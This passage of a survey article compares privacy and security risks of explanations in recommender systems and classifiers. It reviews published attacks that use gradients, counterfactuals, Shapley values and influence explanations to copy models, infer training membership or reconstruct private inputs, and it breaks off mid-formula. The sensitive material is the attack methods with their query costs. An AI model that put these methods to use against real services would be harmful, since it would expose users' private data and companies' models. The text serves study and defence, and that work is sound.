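# Security and privacy risks of explanations in recommender systems, compared with classifiers

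## What does a recommender explain, and what could an attacker want from it?

A recommender system picks a few items for each user from a large catalogue of films, products, songs, jobs or possible friends. Many recommenders also give a reason, such as "because you watched X" or "customers who bought this also bought". Security researchers have shown that explanations of classifiers, another common kind of machine-learning system, can help an attacker copy the model, find out whose data trained it and reconstruct private inputs. Researchers don't yet know whether recommender explanations carry the same risks, because they have aimed nearly all explanation-based attacks at classifiers, while most attacks on recommenders use only the recommendations. The two kinds of system also differ so much in their data and outputs that we can't assume a result for one holds for the other.

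### Classifiers and recommenders

A classifier assigns a case to a category. Its input is a vector, a fixed list of numbers describing the case. For a loan application, these might be income, debts, age and the number of missed payments. The output is a label, such as "approve" or "refuse". Most classifiers also compute a confidence score for each possible label, such as 0.83 for "approve" and 0.17 for "refuse", and some services return these scores too. An explanation of the decision might be an attribution, which gives a number for how much each feature contributed to the result, or a counterfactual, a nearby input that gets the other label ("with 3,000 euros less debt, the answer would have been yes").

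A recommender starts from an interaction matrix, a table of which users have interacted with which items. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm* describes the one for Prime Video as a grid with a row for each customer and a column for each film, holding a one where the customer has seen the film and a blank elsewhere. The recommender estimates how much each customer would want the films they have not seen. Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of Explanations*, write the score of item i for user u as f(hᵤ, hᵢ), where hᵤ and hᵢ are lists of numbers that represent the user and the item, and f converts them into a preference between 0 and 1. The system leaves out items the user already has, ranks the rest by score and shows the first k, called the top-k list. Netflix says it similarly estimates how likely a member is to enjoy each title from the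 member's history, members with similar tastes and facts about the title, and puts the strongest recommendations at the top of the page and the start of each row.

Attacks on classifiers have to be adapted for recommenders. The classic attacks read a classifier's scores directly, but Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, point out that an outsider sees only a recommender's ordered list, not the scores used to make it. They also had to change the target. Attacks on classifiers usually test whether a single record was in the training data, but a person in a recommender is a whole row of the matrix, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether the system had trained on that user's data at all. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, observe that one user's interactions influence what other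 users get, and that two people with similar tastes may receive similar lists even if the system trained on only one of them. That makes it harder to trace an output back to a person. It also means that an output shown to one person can carry information about another, which is normal for a recommender but would be unusual for a loan classifier.

Four families of recommender come up repeatedly in the attack literature.

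Nearest-neighbour methods are the oldest. The user-based version finds the people whose ratings are most like the user's and averages their ratings. Amazon's item-to-item method instead looks up a list of related items for each of a customer's recent purchases and recommends items that appear on several of the lists. Item B counts as related to item A if buyers of A are more likely than the average customer to buy B. According to Amazon Science, the company could recompute these lists for every product daily, even with the hardware of the early 2000s.

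Matrix factorization approximates the big matrix by multiplying two much smaller ones, giving each user and each item a short vector of numbers. The score for a user and an item is the dot product of their vectors. The model can be trained to reproduce known ratings, or only to score items the user has chosen above items the user hasn't (pairwise ranking). These models predict well but are hard to explain, because nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in the vectors.

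Sequential models use the order of a user's history to predict what comes next. *Lost in Sequence* (2025) traces them from factorization combined with simple transition probabilities to recurrent and convolutional neural networks. Order can matter a great deal. When Amazon's researchers tried a neural network on film recommendation, a list of the most popular recent rentals beat it. After they sorted the viewing data by date and had the network predict the following two weeks, it beat the item-to-item method two to one.

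Graph models represent users and items as points, and interactions as lines between them. A graph neural network computes each point's vector from the vectors of its neighbours and their neighbours. *Reason-to-Recommend* (2025) credits this approach with capturing indirect as well as direct relationships.

### The reasons users see

In their survey *Explainable Recommendation*, Zhang and Chen (2020) sort explanations by the information they use and how they are displayed: similar users or items, product features, opinions from reviews, whole sentences, highlighted image regions, and the user's friends. For security, it helps to ask whose data each type of explanation shows.

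An item-based explanation names something from the user's own history. In an example from Quartz's *Netflix finally explains how its “because you watched” recommendation tool works*, the writer had watched *The Keepers*, a documentary series about the murder of a nun, and Netflix then recommended *Spotlight*, *The People vs. OJ Simpson* and *The Office* in a row titled "Because you watched The Keepers". The writer learned nothing private from that title, but anyone else looking at the screen would learn one entry in the writer's viewing history.

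Such explanations need little data beyond what the recommender already holds. *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (Damak, Khenissi and Nasraoui, 2021) defines an item's explainability as the fraction of its most similar items that the user has already interacted with. If the user has watched four of the ten films most similar to a recommended film, that film scores 0.4, and the system can present those four as the reason for the recommendation. The interaction matrix alone is enough to compute this score and its user-based equivalent.

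User-based explanations refer to other people. In Zhang and Chen's illustration, a shopper is shown a camera lens because two similar users, William and Fred, also bought it. Real systems can be less specific. An early study of film recommendations by Herlocker and colleagues, described in the survey, compared a histogram of the neighbours' ratings with a chart of each neighbour's rating and similarity to the user. Zhang and Chen note that explanations based on strangers are unconvincing, and that disclosing other users' information may cause privacy problems in commercial systems. Researchers responded by replacing strangers with friends ("A and B also like the item"), which users find more acceptable. This is not obviously safer, because naming a friend reveals whose preference it is, while an attacker would first have to identify an anonymous neighbour.

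Explanations based on features or reviews refer to the product. A typical template is "You might be interested in [feature], on which this product performs well", and the system chooses the feature for each user. That choice reflects what the system has inferred about the user, even though it looks less revealing than a list of purchases. Some versions use demographic traits directly, as in "80% of customers in your age bought this product". Other systems train a text generator on customers' reviews to write the explanation. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the move from templates and extracted rules to free text written by language models.

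Path explanations justify a recommendation by a chain of links. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) groups these explanations with other methods that rely on side information. The chain might go from a film the user liked to its director, then to another film by the same director. It might also go from the user's camera to another buyer of that camera, then to the lens that buyer chose. The camera explanation exposes the other buyer, just as a user-based explanation would.

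*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) defines a counterfactual explanation as a small set of the user's past interactions whose removal would change the top recommendation. It may look just like an item-based explanation on screen, but it makes the stronger claim that the recommendation depended on the named items. This claim is about the model as well as the user.

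Finally, there are public lists of related items, such as the "people also viewed" boxes on shopping sites. Zhang and Chen mention that industry was using these before academics took explanation seriously. The lists recommend and explain at the same time, since the heading is the reason for the recommendation. Anyone who opens the product page, not just a particular customer, can read a statistic that the shop computed from its customers' behaviour.

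Any of these explanations can be produced in two ways. Some models are built so that their actual workings supply the reason. Others are opaque, and a separate program produces a plausible reason after the decision (a post-hoc explanation). A post-hoc explanation that misdescribes the model should be of little use to someone trying to copy it, but it can still reveal a real person's purchase.

### What an attacker might be after

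Four aims matter here, and explanations could in principle serve any of them.

Model extraction means building a copy of a model, called a surrogate, from its answers to queries. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker can study a good copy at leisure. This has already happened with recommenders, without the use of explanations. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) describes building a surrogate without the original training data, then using it to design fake users to bias the real system.

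Membership inference means deciding whether given data was in the training set. For recommenders, He and colleagues distinguish three targets, which are a user, a single interaction, and a social tie between two users. They also stress that showing a purchase was in the training data differs from guessing that the person probably bought the item, and that researchers can claim the former only if their test data separates the two. The harm depends on the target. Learning that someone uses a video service is usually trivial, but learning that a health recommender was trained on their interaction with a particular treatment may not be.

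Reconstruction means recovering the private data itself, such as a hidden attribute like age, an input record or a past purchase. An item-based explanation can reveal some of this data without an attack, as the Netflix row did to anyone looking over the writer's shoulder.

Poisoning means adding false interactions to the training data to change what the system recommends, typically to push a product into other users' recommendations. NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Recommenders are probably easier to poison than most systems, since they learn from account activity and an attacker can often open accounts. Chen and colleagues describe their poisoning attack as the first on a recommender to exploit counterfactual explanations. They wrote in 2023 that few studies had examined the security or privacy of such explanations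 for recommenders.

The recipient is the user who gets a recommendation and its explanation, and a contributor is any other user whose data shaped them. An attacker may be an onlooker who sees a recipient's screen and wants to learn about that recipient. An attacker may also be a recipient who uses a fake account to learn about contributors, or a contributor who feeds in false interactions to influence what other recipients see. An extraction attack harms the company, but it need not harm users unless the copied model is then used in a further attack. A claim that an explanation is "safe" means little unless we know which of these people it is safe for, and from whom.

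### Measuring what the explanation adds

Suppose an attack that uses explanations works very well. How much of that is the explanations' fault? Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of 25 attack studies, give the comparison that answers this:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here A is the attack and M measures its success, with higher values meaning a more successful attack. The attacker sees the ordinary output o in both terms, but the explanation e only in the first. K is the auxiliary information, meaning what the attacker already knows about the target, and Q is the number of queries allowed. Both must be the same in the two terms. The difference Δ is the marginal leakage. If an attacker identifies members correctly 70 times in 100 from top-k lists alone, and 74 times with the explanations added, the marginal leakage is four percentage points.

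The baseline attack, which uses no explanations, can be very accurate. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues inferred membership from recommendation lists and users' histories and reached an AUC of 0.987. (AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Their set-up made the attack easier, because members received personal picks while non-members received only the most popular items, a gap that many real services would not show. But on that system, an explanation-based attack with an AUC of 0.99 would do barely better than the attack without explanations.

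An attack that uses explanations may also succeed partly because of other features of its design. Oksuz and colleagues cite a membership attack on image classifiers that used explanations to guide a new way of perturbing the images, but a version without explanations also did substantially better than older attacks. For recommenders, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of explanations appropriately by training their surrogate with and without counterfactual explanations, on one film dataset and one target model. The surrogate trained with them was more accurate. Their comparison of the finished attack with rival poisoning methods is harder to interpret because the rivals also differ in design.

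Marginal leakage also depends heavily on K. If an attacker already has a user's full history and the public related-items lists, they may be able to work out the "because you watched" line themselves, in which case showing it leaks nothing more. For an attacker who knows only the user's name, the same line may account for all the leakage. Public related-items lists don't fit the formula neatly because the recommendation and the explanation are one object. The explanation can't be removed from the output, so the only baseline left is a shop that doesn't publish the list.

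## What have explanations been shown to leak from classifiers?

Of the 25 attack studies that Oksuz and colleagues review, 13 concern extraction, nine membership inference and four reconstruction (one study covers two of these). The evidence is strongest for extraction. Several attacks recover a simple model exactly, and a few experiments run the same attack with and without the explanation to measure what the explanation adds. The membership inference results are less consistent, and an attack that works well on one dataset may do no better than guessing on another.

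### Copying a model from attributions

Many explanation tools present a model's gradient, or something computed from it, as the importance of each feature. The gradient lists the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. A linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so increasing xᵢ by one changes the output by wᵢ, whatever the other features are. The gradient at any input is therefore (w₁, w₂, …, w_d), which is the entire model, and an attacker who sees it for one input can compute the output for every other input.

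Most classifiers turn the weighted sum into a probability with an S-shaped function. The gradient is then f(x)(1 − f(x)) times the weights, so the attacker also needs the confidence score f(x) to divide out that factor and recover the weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) calculates how many queries this takes for a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. The attacker needs one query with the gradient and 784 without it, because each answer without the gradient gives only one equation in the 784 unknown weights.

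They also proved that an attacker can use gradients to recover the weights of a neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit outputs zero until its weighted input turns positive, and then its output rises linearly. While the same units are on, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. When the input crosses the point where another unit switches on, the gradient changes by that unit's weights, apart from the sign. The attacker draws a random line through the input space, finds these changes by repeatedly halving the search interval, and gets one unit's weights from each. For h hidden units, the attacker needs another 2h queries to determine the signs. The total number of queries grows as h log h and doesn't depend on the number of input features d, while an attacker without gradients needs roughly d times as many. The proof assumes exact gradients and hidden units with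 linearly independent weights, which rules out networks with more hidden units than input features.

For deeper networks, the evidence comes from experiments comparing a surrogate trained to match the target's outputs and gradients with one trained to match only the outputs. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the surrogate of a convolutional network needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy with gradients and 1,000 without them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same kind of network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. When the attacker tried to copy VGG11 using a ResNet-18, gradients hardly helped.

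This is close to an ideal measurement of marginal leakage, because the two surrogates differ only in whether they had the gradient. Counting queries somewhat overstates the gradient's advantage, since an ordinary answer on MNIST contains ten numbers and a gradient contains at least 784. But the count still matters to a company that charges by the query or limits queries, because an attacker with gradients could copy its model with a hundredth as many.

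A service might process the gradient before showing it. Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, and it made practically no difference to their attack. MEGEX, a later attack by Miura and colleagues, needs no real images because it generates its own queries. According to Oksuz and colleagues, raw gradients let MEGEX reach 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while a version without explanations took 20 million. Processed gradients helped the attack on simpler image sets but were less effective on CIFAR-10. So processing may protect a model from some attacks, but I don't expect it to work in general.

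Cruder attributions can help too. Yan and colleagues, whose work the systematization also covers, trained surrogates of image classifiers to reproduce feature-importance maps as well as predictions. Accuracy was higher than with the same set-up trained on predictions alone, by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues, uses importance scores to choose which features to vary in the next query. It closely copied a simple model of breast cancer data with 100 queries, but failed on images, where the importance of a single pixel gives an attacker little information.

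*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to graph neural networks that classify molecules, where the explanation gives each atom an importance score. Raw scores from two models can differ widely in scale, so the paper's attack, EGSteal, trains the surrogate to rank the atoms in the same order as the target. For each pair of atoms where the target ranks i above j, the training penalty is −log σ(E′ᵢ − E′ⱼ), where E′ is the surrogate's importance score and σ is the sigmoid function. The penalty is large when the surrogate ranks the pair in the wrong order. EGSteal also deletes some of the unimportant atoms and assumes that the label stays the same, which yields extra training examples without extra queries.

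EGSteal's surrogate agreed with the target on 86% of test molecules from the NCI109 dataset, compared with 74% for a surrogate trained on predictions alone. EGSteal differs from the prediction-only attack only in two additions, both of which use the explanations, so the 12-point gap is a fair estimate of how much the explanations leak beyond the predictions. On a dataset of HIV-related molecules, EGSteal's surrogate was better than its best rival at telling the two kinds of molecule apart, with an AUC of 0.66 against 0.60, but it agreed with the target less often, in 95.5% of cases against 97.6%. One label is rare in that dataset, and the rival's agreement was identical in every run, which suggests that the rival gave every molecule the common label.

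### Copying a model from counterfactuals

A lender is much more likely to show loan applicants a counterfactual than a gradient, because a counterfactual shows them what to change. A good counterfactual lies just across the decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one label and inputs that get the other, so it also gives an attacker some information about where the boundary is.

In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) tested a straightforward attack in which the attacker submits cases, gets back each one's label and a counterfactual with the opposite label, and trains a surrogate on both. The targets were small neural networks that predicted income from US census records, reoffending from Florida criminal records, and default from Taiwanese credit-card records. With 1,000 queries drawn from the same population as the target's data,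 the surrogates agreed with their targets about 94%, 93% and 98% of the time, respectively. On the census data, agreement was still 93% when the attacker knew only each feature's separate distribution, and about 85% when the attacker knew nothing about the distribution. Knowing the target's architecture made little difference.

The comparison with an attack that uses labels alone is less convincing. Counterfactuals clearly help the attacker, but the label-only baseline is weak, which makes them look more dangerous than they are. On the census data, the label-only surrogate had 8,059 queries and agreed with the target only 81% of the time. Its accuracy was 76%, about what a program would get by always answering "below $50,000", because about three-quarters of the people in the data earn less than that. Eight thousand labels should be enough to train a better model. On the Florida data, the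 label-only surrogate's agreement rose from 71% to 85% when the attacker tried several network designs, which cut the advantage of counterfactuals from 21 points to 7.

*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) improves how an attacker uses counterfactuals to train a surrogate model. A random query usually lies far from the classifier's decision boundary, while its counterfactual lies close to it. A surrogate trained on the two tends to place its own boundary about halfway between them, away from the true one. The attacker therefore submits the counterfactual as a new query and gets a second counterfactual, which lies on the original query's side and is also close to the boundary. The attacker then trains the surrogate on the two counterfactuals.

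For a linear classifier, one pair gives an exact copy. If θ is the weight vector and x₀ is the point where the attacker's path crosses the boundary, the two counterfactuals are

c = x₀ + aθ and c′ = x₀ − aθ

for some number a. Their midpoint is x₀, which lies on the boundary, and their difference is a multiple of θ, which gives the boundary's direction. A point and a direction fix a straight boundary completely. This needs a service that returns the nearest counterfactual and that explains approvals as well as refusals. The second condition may well fail in practice, since a bank has little reason to tell successful applicants how they could have been turned down, and Wang and colleagues accept that such explanations are uncommon.

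The DualCF paper gives no such proof for nonlinear models. In tests on five datasets with neural networks as targets, DualCF produced the copies that agreed best with the target when queries were few. As the number of queries grew, the results of all the attacks, including the one that used only labels, drew closer together. In these tests, counterfactuals mostly reduced the number of queries the attacker needed, rather than exposing a model that couldn't be copied without them.

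Decision trees are more exposed. A tree classifies an input by comparing its features with thresholds, such as an income of 30,000, and its decision boundary runs along those thresholds. The nearest counterfactual sits at a threshold, so it reveals both the feature and the cut-off. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an attack that recovers decision trees and tree ensembles so exactly that the copy gives the same answer on every possible input. The paper also proves bounds on how many queries the attack uses compared with the best possible strategy. According to Oksuz and colleagues, in many settings it needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier attack on trees. The guarantee depends on getting optimal counterfactuals, and a tool wouldn't meet that condition if it traded closeness for variety, as the one in Aïvodji and colleagues'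 experiments can.

### Finding out whose data trained the model

Membership attacks work because training moves a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so records the model has never seen are more likely to lie near the boundary. The effect is strongest when the model overfits, meaning it does much better on its training records than on new ones.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, built an attack on this that needs a single number. The attacker takes the gradient explanation φ of a record and computes its variance,

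Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − μ)²

where μ is the average of the entries. If the variance is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. Far from the boundary, small changes to the features barely affect the output, so every entry is near zero and the variance is small. Close to the boundary, the output changes steeply and the entries are large. Adding up the absolute values of the entries works just as well, so what gives members away is the size of the gradient. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains a few models of their own on similar data, where they know who the members are. Three such models gave a nearly optimal threshold.

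The attack succeeded on two of six datasets. One held the shopping records of 197,324 customers, each with 600 yes-or-no entries, and the model sorted customers into 100 groups. The other held Texas hospital stays, with 6,170 features. Both models overfitted. The shopping model classified 100% of its training records correctly and 75% of new ones, and the Texas model 98% and 52%. On census records and a set of diabetic patients, where the models were about equally accurate on training records and new ones, no attack beat guessing. Overfitting alone wasn't enough for an attack to succeed, though. The gradient attack failed on one image classifier that scored 97% on training images and 29% on new ones, because gradients vary so much from image to image that it's hard to tell from them which images were in the training set.

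The number of features also affects leakage. Shokri and colleagues generated artificial datasets of 20,000 points with between 1 and 10,000 features. Below about 100 features, the size of the gradient had almost no correlation with membership in the training set. With so few dimensions, the points fill the space densely, so the decision boundary has little room to vary and members are as likely as non-members to lie near it. A correlation appeared at around 1,000 features, then weakened as the number grew further and the networks began to fail even on their training data.

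Explanations may leak nothing extra if the service already publishes confidence scores. When Shokri and colleagues gave an attack model the explanation, the prediction and the loss (the model's error on the record) together, it did no better than with the strongest of the three alone. Their explanation attack matters most for a service that hides its scores and shows only a label and an explanation.

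They also tried the attack on SmoothGrad and on LIME, a tool that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. The attack did no better than guessing on either. The LIME test used only 1,000 training records per model, and at that size even the raw-gradient attack failed on the shopping data, so that half of the test is weak evidence about whether LIME is safe. Shokri and colleagues suspect that the attack failed on SmoothGrad and LIME because both probe the model with unrealistic inputs. They regard this as a flaw because, if a model has memorized a record, a good explanation ought to reflect that.

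### Explanations that return training records

Some explanations hand over training data directly. A method by Koh and Liang explains a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. The influence of record x on the decision about y is the change in the loss on y when the model is retrained without x:

I_y(x) = L(y, θ₋ₓ) − L(y, θ)

Some explanations show the training records that most influenced a prediction, measured by comparing the full model with one trained without each record. A training record often strongly influences the model's prediction for that same record, so an attacker can submit a record and check whether the explanation returns it. If it does, the attacker knows for certain that the record was in the training data.

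Shokri and colleagues tested this on simple classifiers with about 2,000 training records each. When explanations showed the five most influential records, 21% of the census records, 24% of the dog and fish photographs and 63% of the diabetic patients' records were revealed by their own explanations. The share was much higher in some small groups than in their dataset as a whole, as these figures for five-record explanations show.

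| Group | Share of dataset | Group members revealed | Whole dataset revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, in the dog and fish photographs | 0.6% | 84% | 24% |
| Patients aged 0 to 10 | 0.2% | 100% | 63% |
| Asian American patients | 0.6% | 70% | 63% |
| Asian and Pacific Islanders, in the census data | 3% | 40% | 21% |
| Black people, in the census data | 10% | 16% | 21% |
| People aged 10 to 20, in the census data | 5% | 1% | 21% |

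The last two rows show that being in a minority isn't enough to put someone at risk. Almost nobody under 20 in the census data earns more than $50,000, so the model can predict their income from age alone, without memorizing individual records. The people at risk seem to be those whose records don't fit the general pattern, which is more common in small groups. Some of the groups are tiny (0.2% of 2,000 records is four children), so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

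The attacker can also try to recover the whole training set. Random queries soon stop revealing new records, because a few unusual records are influential almost everywhere and keep reappearing. In Shokri and colleagues' algorithm, each time a record appears, the attacker works out where in the input space its influence is zero and chooses the next query from there, so that a different record appears. Each step uses up one dimension of the space, so the method recovers roughly as many records as there are features. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs, in the form of the 2,048 numbers that the classifier used for each one. On the census and patient data, which have 104 and 127 features, it recovered only 92 and 81 of 2,000 records.

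A simpler method, in which the attacker submits each recovered record as the next query, did better on those two datasets. It typically recovers a little more than the largest group of records that all lead to one another. That group averaged 167 records in the census data and 228 in the patient data. Many records never influence another record's prediction enough to appear in an explanation, so this method can't reach them.

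### Distance to the counterfactual

Counterfactuals can also reveal membership, for the same geometric reason. If training pushes the boundary away from the training records, members should need a larger change to get the other label. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) measured the distance from a record to its counterfactual and guessed "member" when it was large. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) describes their second, more elaborate version, in which the attacker trains models on similar data and estimates a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed distance for a member divided by its probability for a non-member.

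The results depended heavily on the setting. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, the likelihood-ratio attack reached an AUC of 0.679 with one method of generating counterfactuals, according to Oksuz and colleagues. When it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it caught 5.13% of members, compared with 1% for guessing. In several settings on census and diabetes data, the results were close to chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that their attacks beat loss-based attacks when the data had enough dimensions, which fits what Shokri and colleagues saw with gradients. But HELOC has only a couple of dozen features, so a threshold of about 100 features can't hold for every model and explanation.

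A more recent experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues (2026), also in the systematization, found a larger effect. On a single dataset of brain-wave recordings, adding counterfactual explanations raised a membership attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

The highest membership scores come from an attack on image classifiers by Liu and colleagues (2024). The attacker uses an explanation to rank the parts of an image by importance, alters the most or least important parts step by step, and records how the model's confidence falls. Members and non-members produce different curves. With seven explanation methods on CIFAR-100, the AUC was between 0.915 and 0.931. At a threshold that flagged one non-member in a thousand, the attack caught 2.2% to 3.7% of members. The seven methods included SmoothGrad and LIME, and Shokri and colleagues' attack had failed with both, so a failed attack is weak evidence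 that an explanation is safe. Liu and colleagues' attack also did well without explanations, so explanations account for only part of the 0.93.

### Recovering private inputs

The membership attacks above concern people in the training data. An explanation can also put the person whose case it describes at risk, even if the model never trained on their record.

Shapley values are a common kind of attribution. They give each feature its average contribution to the output, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature i is

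φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi (2024) proved that the input to a linear regression can be reconstructed without error from exact Shapley values. For example, suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for every 1,000 euros of income, and the average income is 30,000 euros. If an applicant's report gives income a contribution of +20 points, the applicant earns 10,000 euros more than average, or 40,000 euros.

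Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) attacked nonlinear models, where the attacker has to learn how explanations relate to inputs. The attacker sends their own inputs to the service, collects the explanations, and trains a program to reconstruct the inputs from them. They then run the program on another customer's explanation report. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and the attack recovered important features more reliably than unimportant ones. That makes sense, because a feature that barely affects the output has a Shapley value near zero whatever its own value is.

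Duddu and Boutet (2022) trained a classifier to predict a single hidden attribute, such as race or sex, from a model's explanations. Across four datasets and four families of model, it predicted the attribute more accurately from explanations than from the model's predictions. This held even when the attribute had been removed from the data, because other features correlate with it and their attributions reflect that correlation. Adding the predictions to the explanations didn't consistently improve accuracy, and sometimes reduced it. Comparing explanations with predictions doesn't quite measure how much explanations leak beyond what predictions already leak. Still, the result suggests that removing a sensitive attribute from the data doesn't stop explanations from revealing it.

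The Shapley attack exposes the person who receives the explanation, while a membership attack exposes someone whose data was used to train the model, so the two need different protection. Training with differential privacy, for instance, limits what an attacker can learn about the training records, but it doesn't protect a new applicant's income, which isn't in those records.

### How the attacker gets the explanation

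Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe. The risk depends on which signal the explanation releases, what the attacker is after and what they already know. It also depends on how they get hold of the explanation, for which the systematization distinguishes five paths:

- The service returns the explanation to the attacker's own query. Most of the extraction attacks work this way.
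- The attacker computes an explanation without the service's help, for example by training a surrogate on its predictions and explaining that.
- The service explains a decision to someone else, and the attacker obtains the report through a leak, theft or sharing. Luo and colleagues' attack needs this for its final step.
- The attacker has privileged access to the model or its training, as a developer or auditor might. One membership attack uses influence scores that only such a person could compute.
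- The company publishes a simplified model that explains its real one as a whole. Naretto and colleagues found that such a model can reveal more about membership than the original.

Closing one path leaves the others open. A company that switches off its explanation service closes the first path but not the second, and a limit on queries doesn't protect against a stolen report. By analogy, someone who reads "because you watched X" over a subscriber's shoulder is on the third path, and a public list of related items somewhat resembles the fifth, but the systematization doesn't discuss either example.

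More detailed explanations can leak more. Several counterfactuals per query help an extraction attack more than one does, and a fuller set of importance maps helps an attacker reconstruct images. But a detailed explanation may be no use to an attack if it lacks the particular signal the attack needs. The 2026 study DeepLeak compared 15 explanation methods and found that properties such as sensitivity and sparsity predicted membership leakage better than the broad type of method did.

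The 25 studies attack models of images, tables, sensor readings and graphs, and none attacks a recommender. Oksuz and colleagues, whose search ran to 2 August 2026, note that sequential data and text have had little attention. Chen and colleagues' poisoning attack on a recommender isn't among the 25, probably because it was designed to manipulate recommendations rather than steal a model or private data.

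Of these experiments, the one on Shokri and colleagues' shopping dataset is the closest to a recommender. Each customer is represented by 600 yes-or-no entries, much like a row of an interaction matrix, and the gradient attack worked on this data. But the model sorted customers into 100 groups, and the attacker saw a gradient with 600 numbers, which an explanation like "customers who bought this also bought" does not show to a shopper.

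## What do gradients, decision boundaries and counterfactuals become in a recommender?

Recommender explanations contain versions of the gradients and counterfactuals that help attackers copy classifiers, but they usually reveal less of the model. Comparing a linear classifier with a linear recommender shows why.

### A worked example

A linear item-to-item recommender scores a candidate by adding up its weights with the items in the user's history. EASE and SLIM are two such models. Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, write their scores as a row of a weight matrix multiplied by the history:

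s_i = w_i1 x_1 + w_i2 x_2 + … + w_in x_n

Here x_j is 1 if the user has interacted with item j and 0 if not, and w_ij is the weight that connects past item j with candidate i.

The numbers in this example are invented. A user has watched films A, B and C, and the service recommends one film, so k is 1. Candidate T has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with A, B and C, and candidate U has weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3.

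| History | Score of T | Score of U | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.0 | 0.8 | T |
| B, C (without A) | 0.4 | 0.7 | U |
| A, C (without B) | 0.7 | 0.4 | T |
| A, B (without C) | 0.9 | 0.5 | T |

Exact attributions for T are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, so they give an attacker three entries of the weight matrix. If the service instead says "Because you watched A", and always names the past film with the largest weight, the attacker learns only that A's weight with T is larger than B's or C's, and learns nothing about U.

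The counterfactual explanation is {A}, because T loses first place without A but keeps it without B or without C. If the attacker also knows that U takes over, the explanation amounts to one inequality between sums of weights:

w_TB + w_TC < w_UB + w_UC

In numbers, 0.4 is less than 0.7. The attacker already knew from the recommendation that T scores higher than U on the full history. From these two facts, the attacker can conclude that w_TA is larger than w_UA, but not by how much.

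One gradient of a linear classifier reveals the whole model, because the model has only one weight per feature. A linear recommender has a weight for every pair of items. MovieLens 1M, a set of film ratings that researchers often use, has 3,381 films after the usual filtering, so a linear model of it has about 11.4 million weights, of which the attributions above would reveal three.

Some recommenders have fewer independent numbers to steal. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of matrix factorization that computes the user's vector with a simple projection of the history. Its scores still have the form above, but its weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. With 20 dimensions, about 135,000 numbers would determine all 11.4 million weights. An attacker who collected enough exact attributions could in principle work out the remaining weights,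 though this is only an inference from the algebra.

An attacker with a fake account could also learn the counterfactual's inequality without an explanation, by giving the account a history of B and C and seeing that U comes first. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (Kaffes, Sacharidis and Giannopoulos, 2021) describes a program that generates explanations in much the same way. It requests a user's top 20, picks the third item, and then requests new lists for altered histories until that item falls below rank 20 or it uses up a fixed budget of requests. An exhaustive search found short explanations but failed in more than a tenth of cases, while the paper's guided searches found short ones every time. So for someone who can edit a history freely, a counterfactual mainly saves queries, as it did with classifiers.

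Exact attributions can reveal the actual weights, which can't be determined from any number of lists. Suppose the service added 0.2 to every candidate's weight with A. Every candidate's score for a person who had watched A would rise by 0.2, so all the lists would stay the same. An attacker who only wants a working copy doesn't need the actual weights, because a copy with shifted weights makes the same recommendations.

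### Gradients of a history of ones and zeros

The raw gradient of T's score would reveal more than the three attributions because it contains T's weight with every item in the catalogue, including films the user has never watched. Explanation methods for recommenders usually leave out the entries for unwatched films, and *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) explains why.

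Their starting point is path integration, which compares the user's history x with a baseline history z. It moves from z to x in small steps and adds up the gradients on the way:

m_i = (x_i − z_i) × (average gradient for item i along the path)

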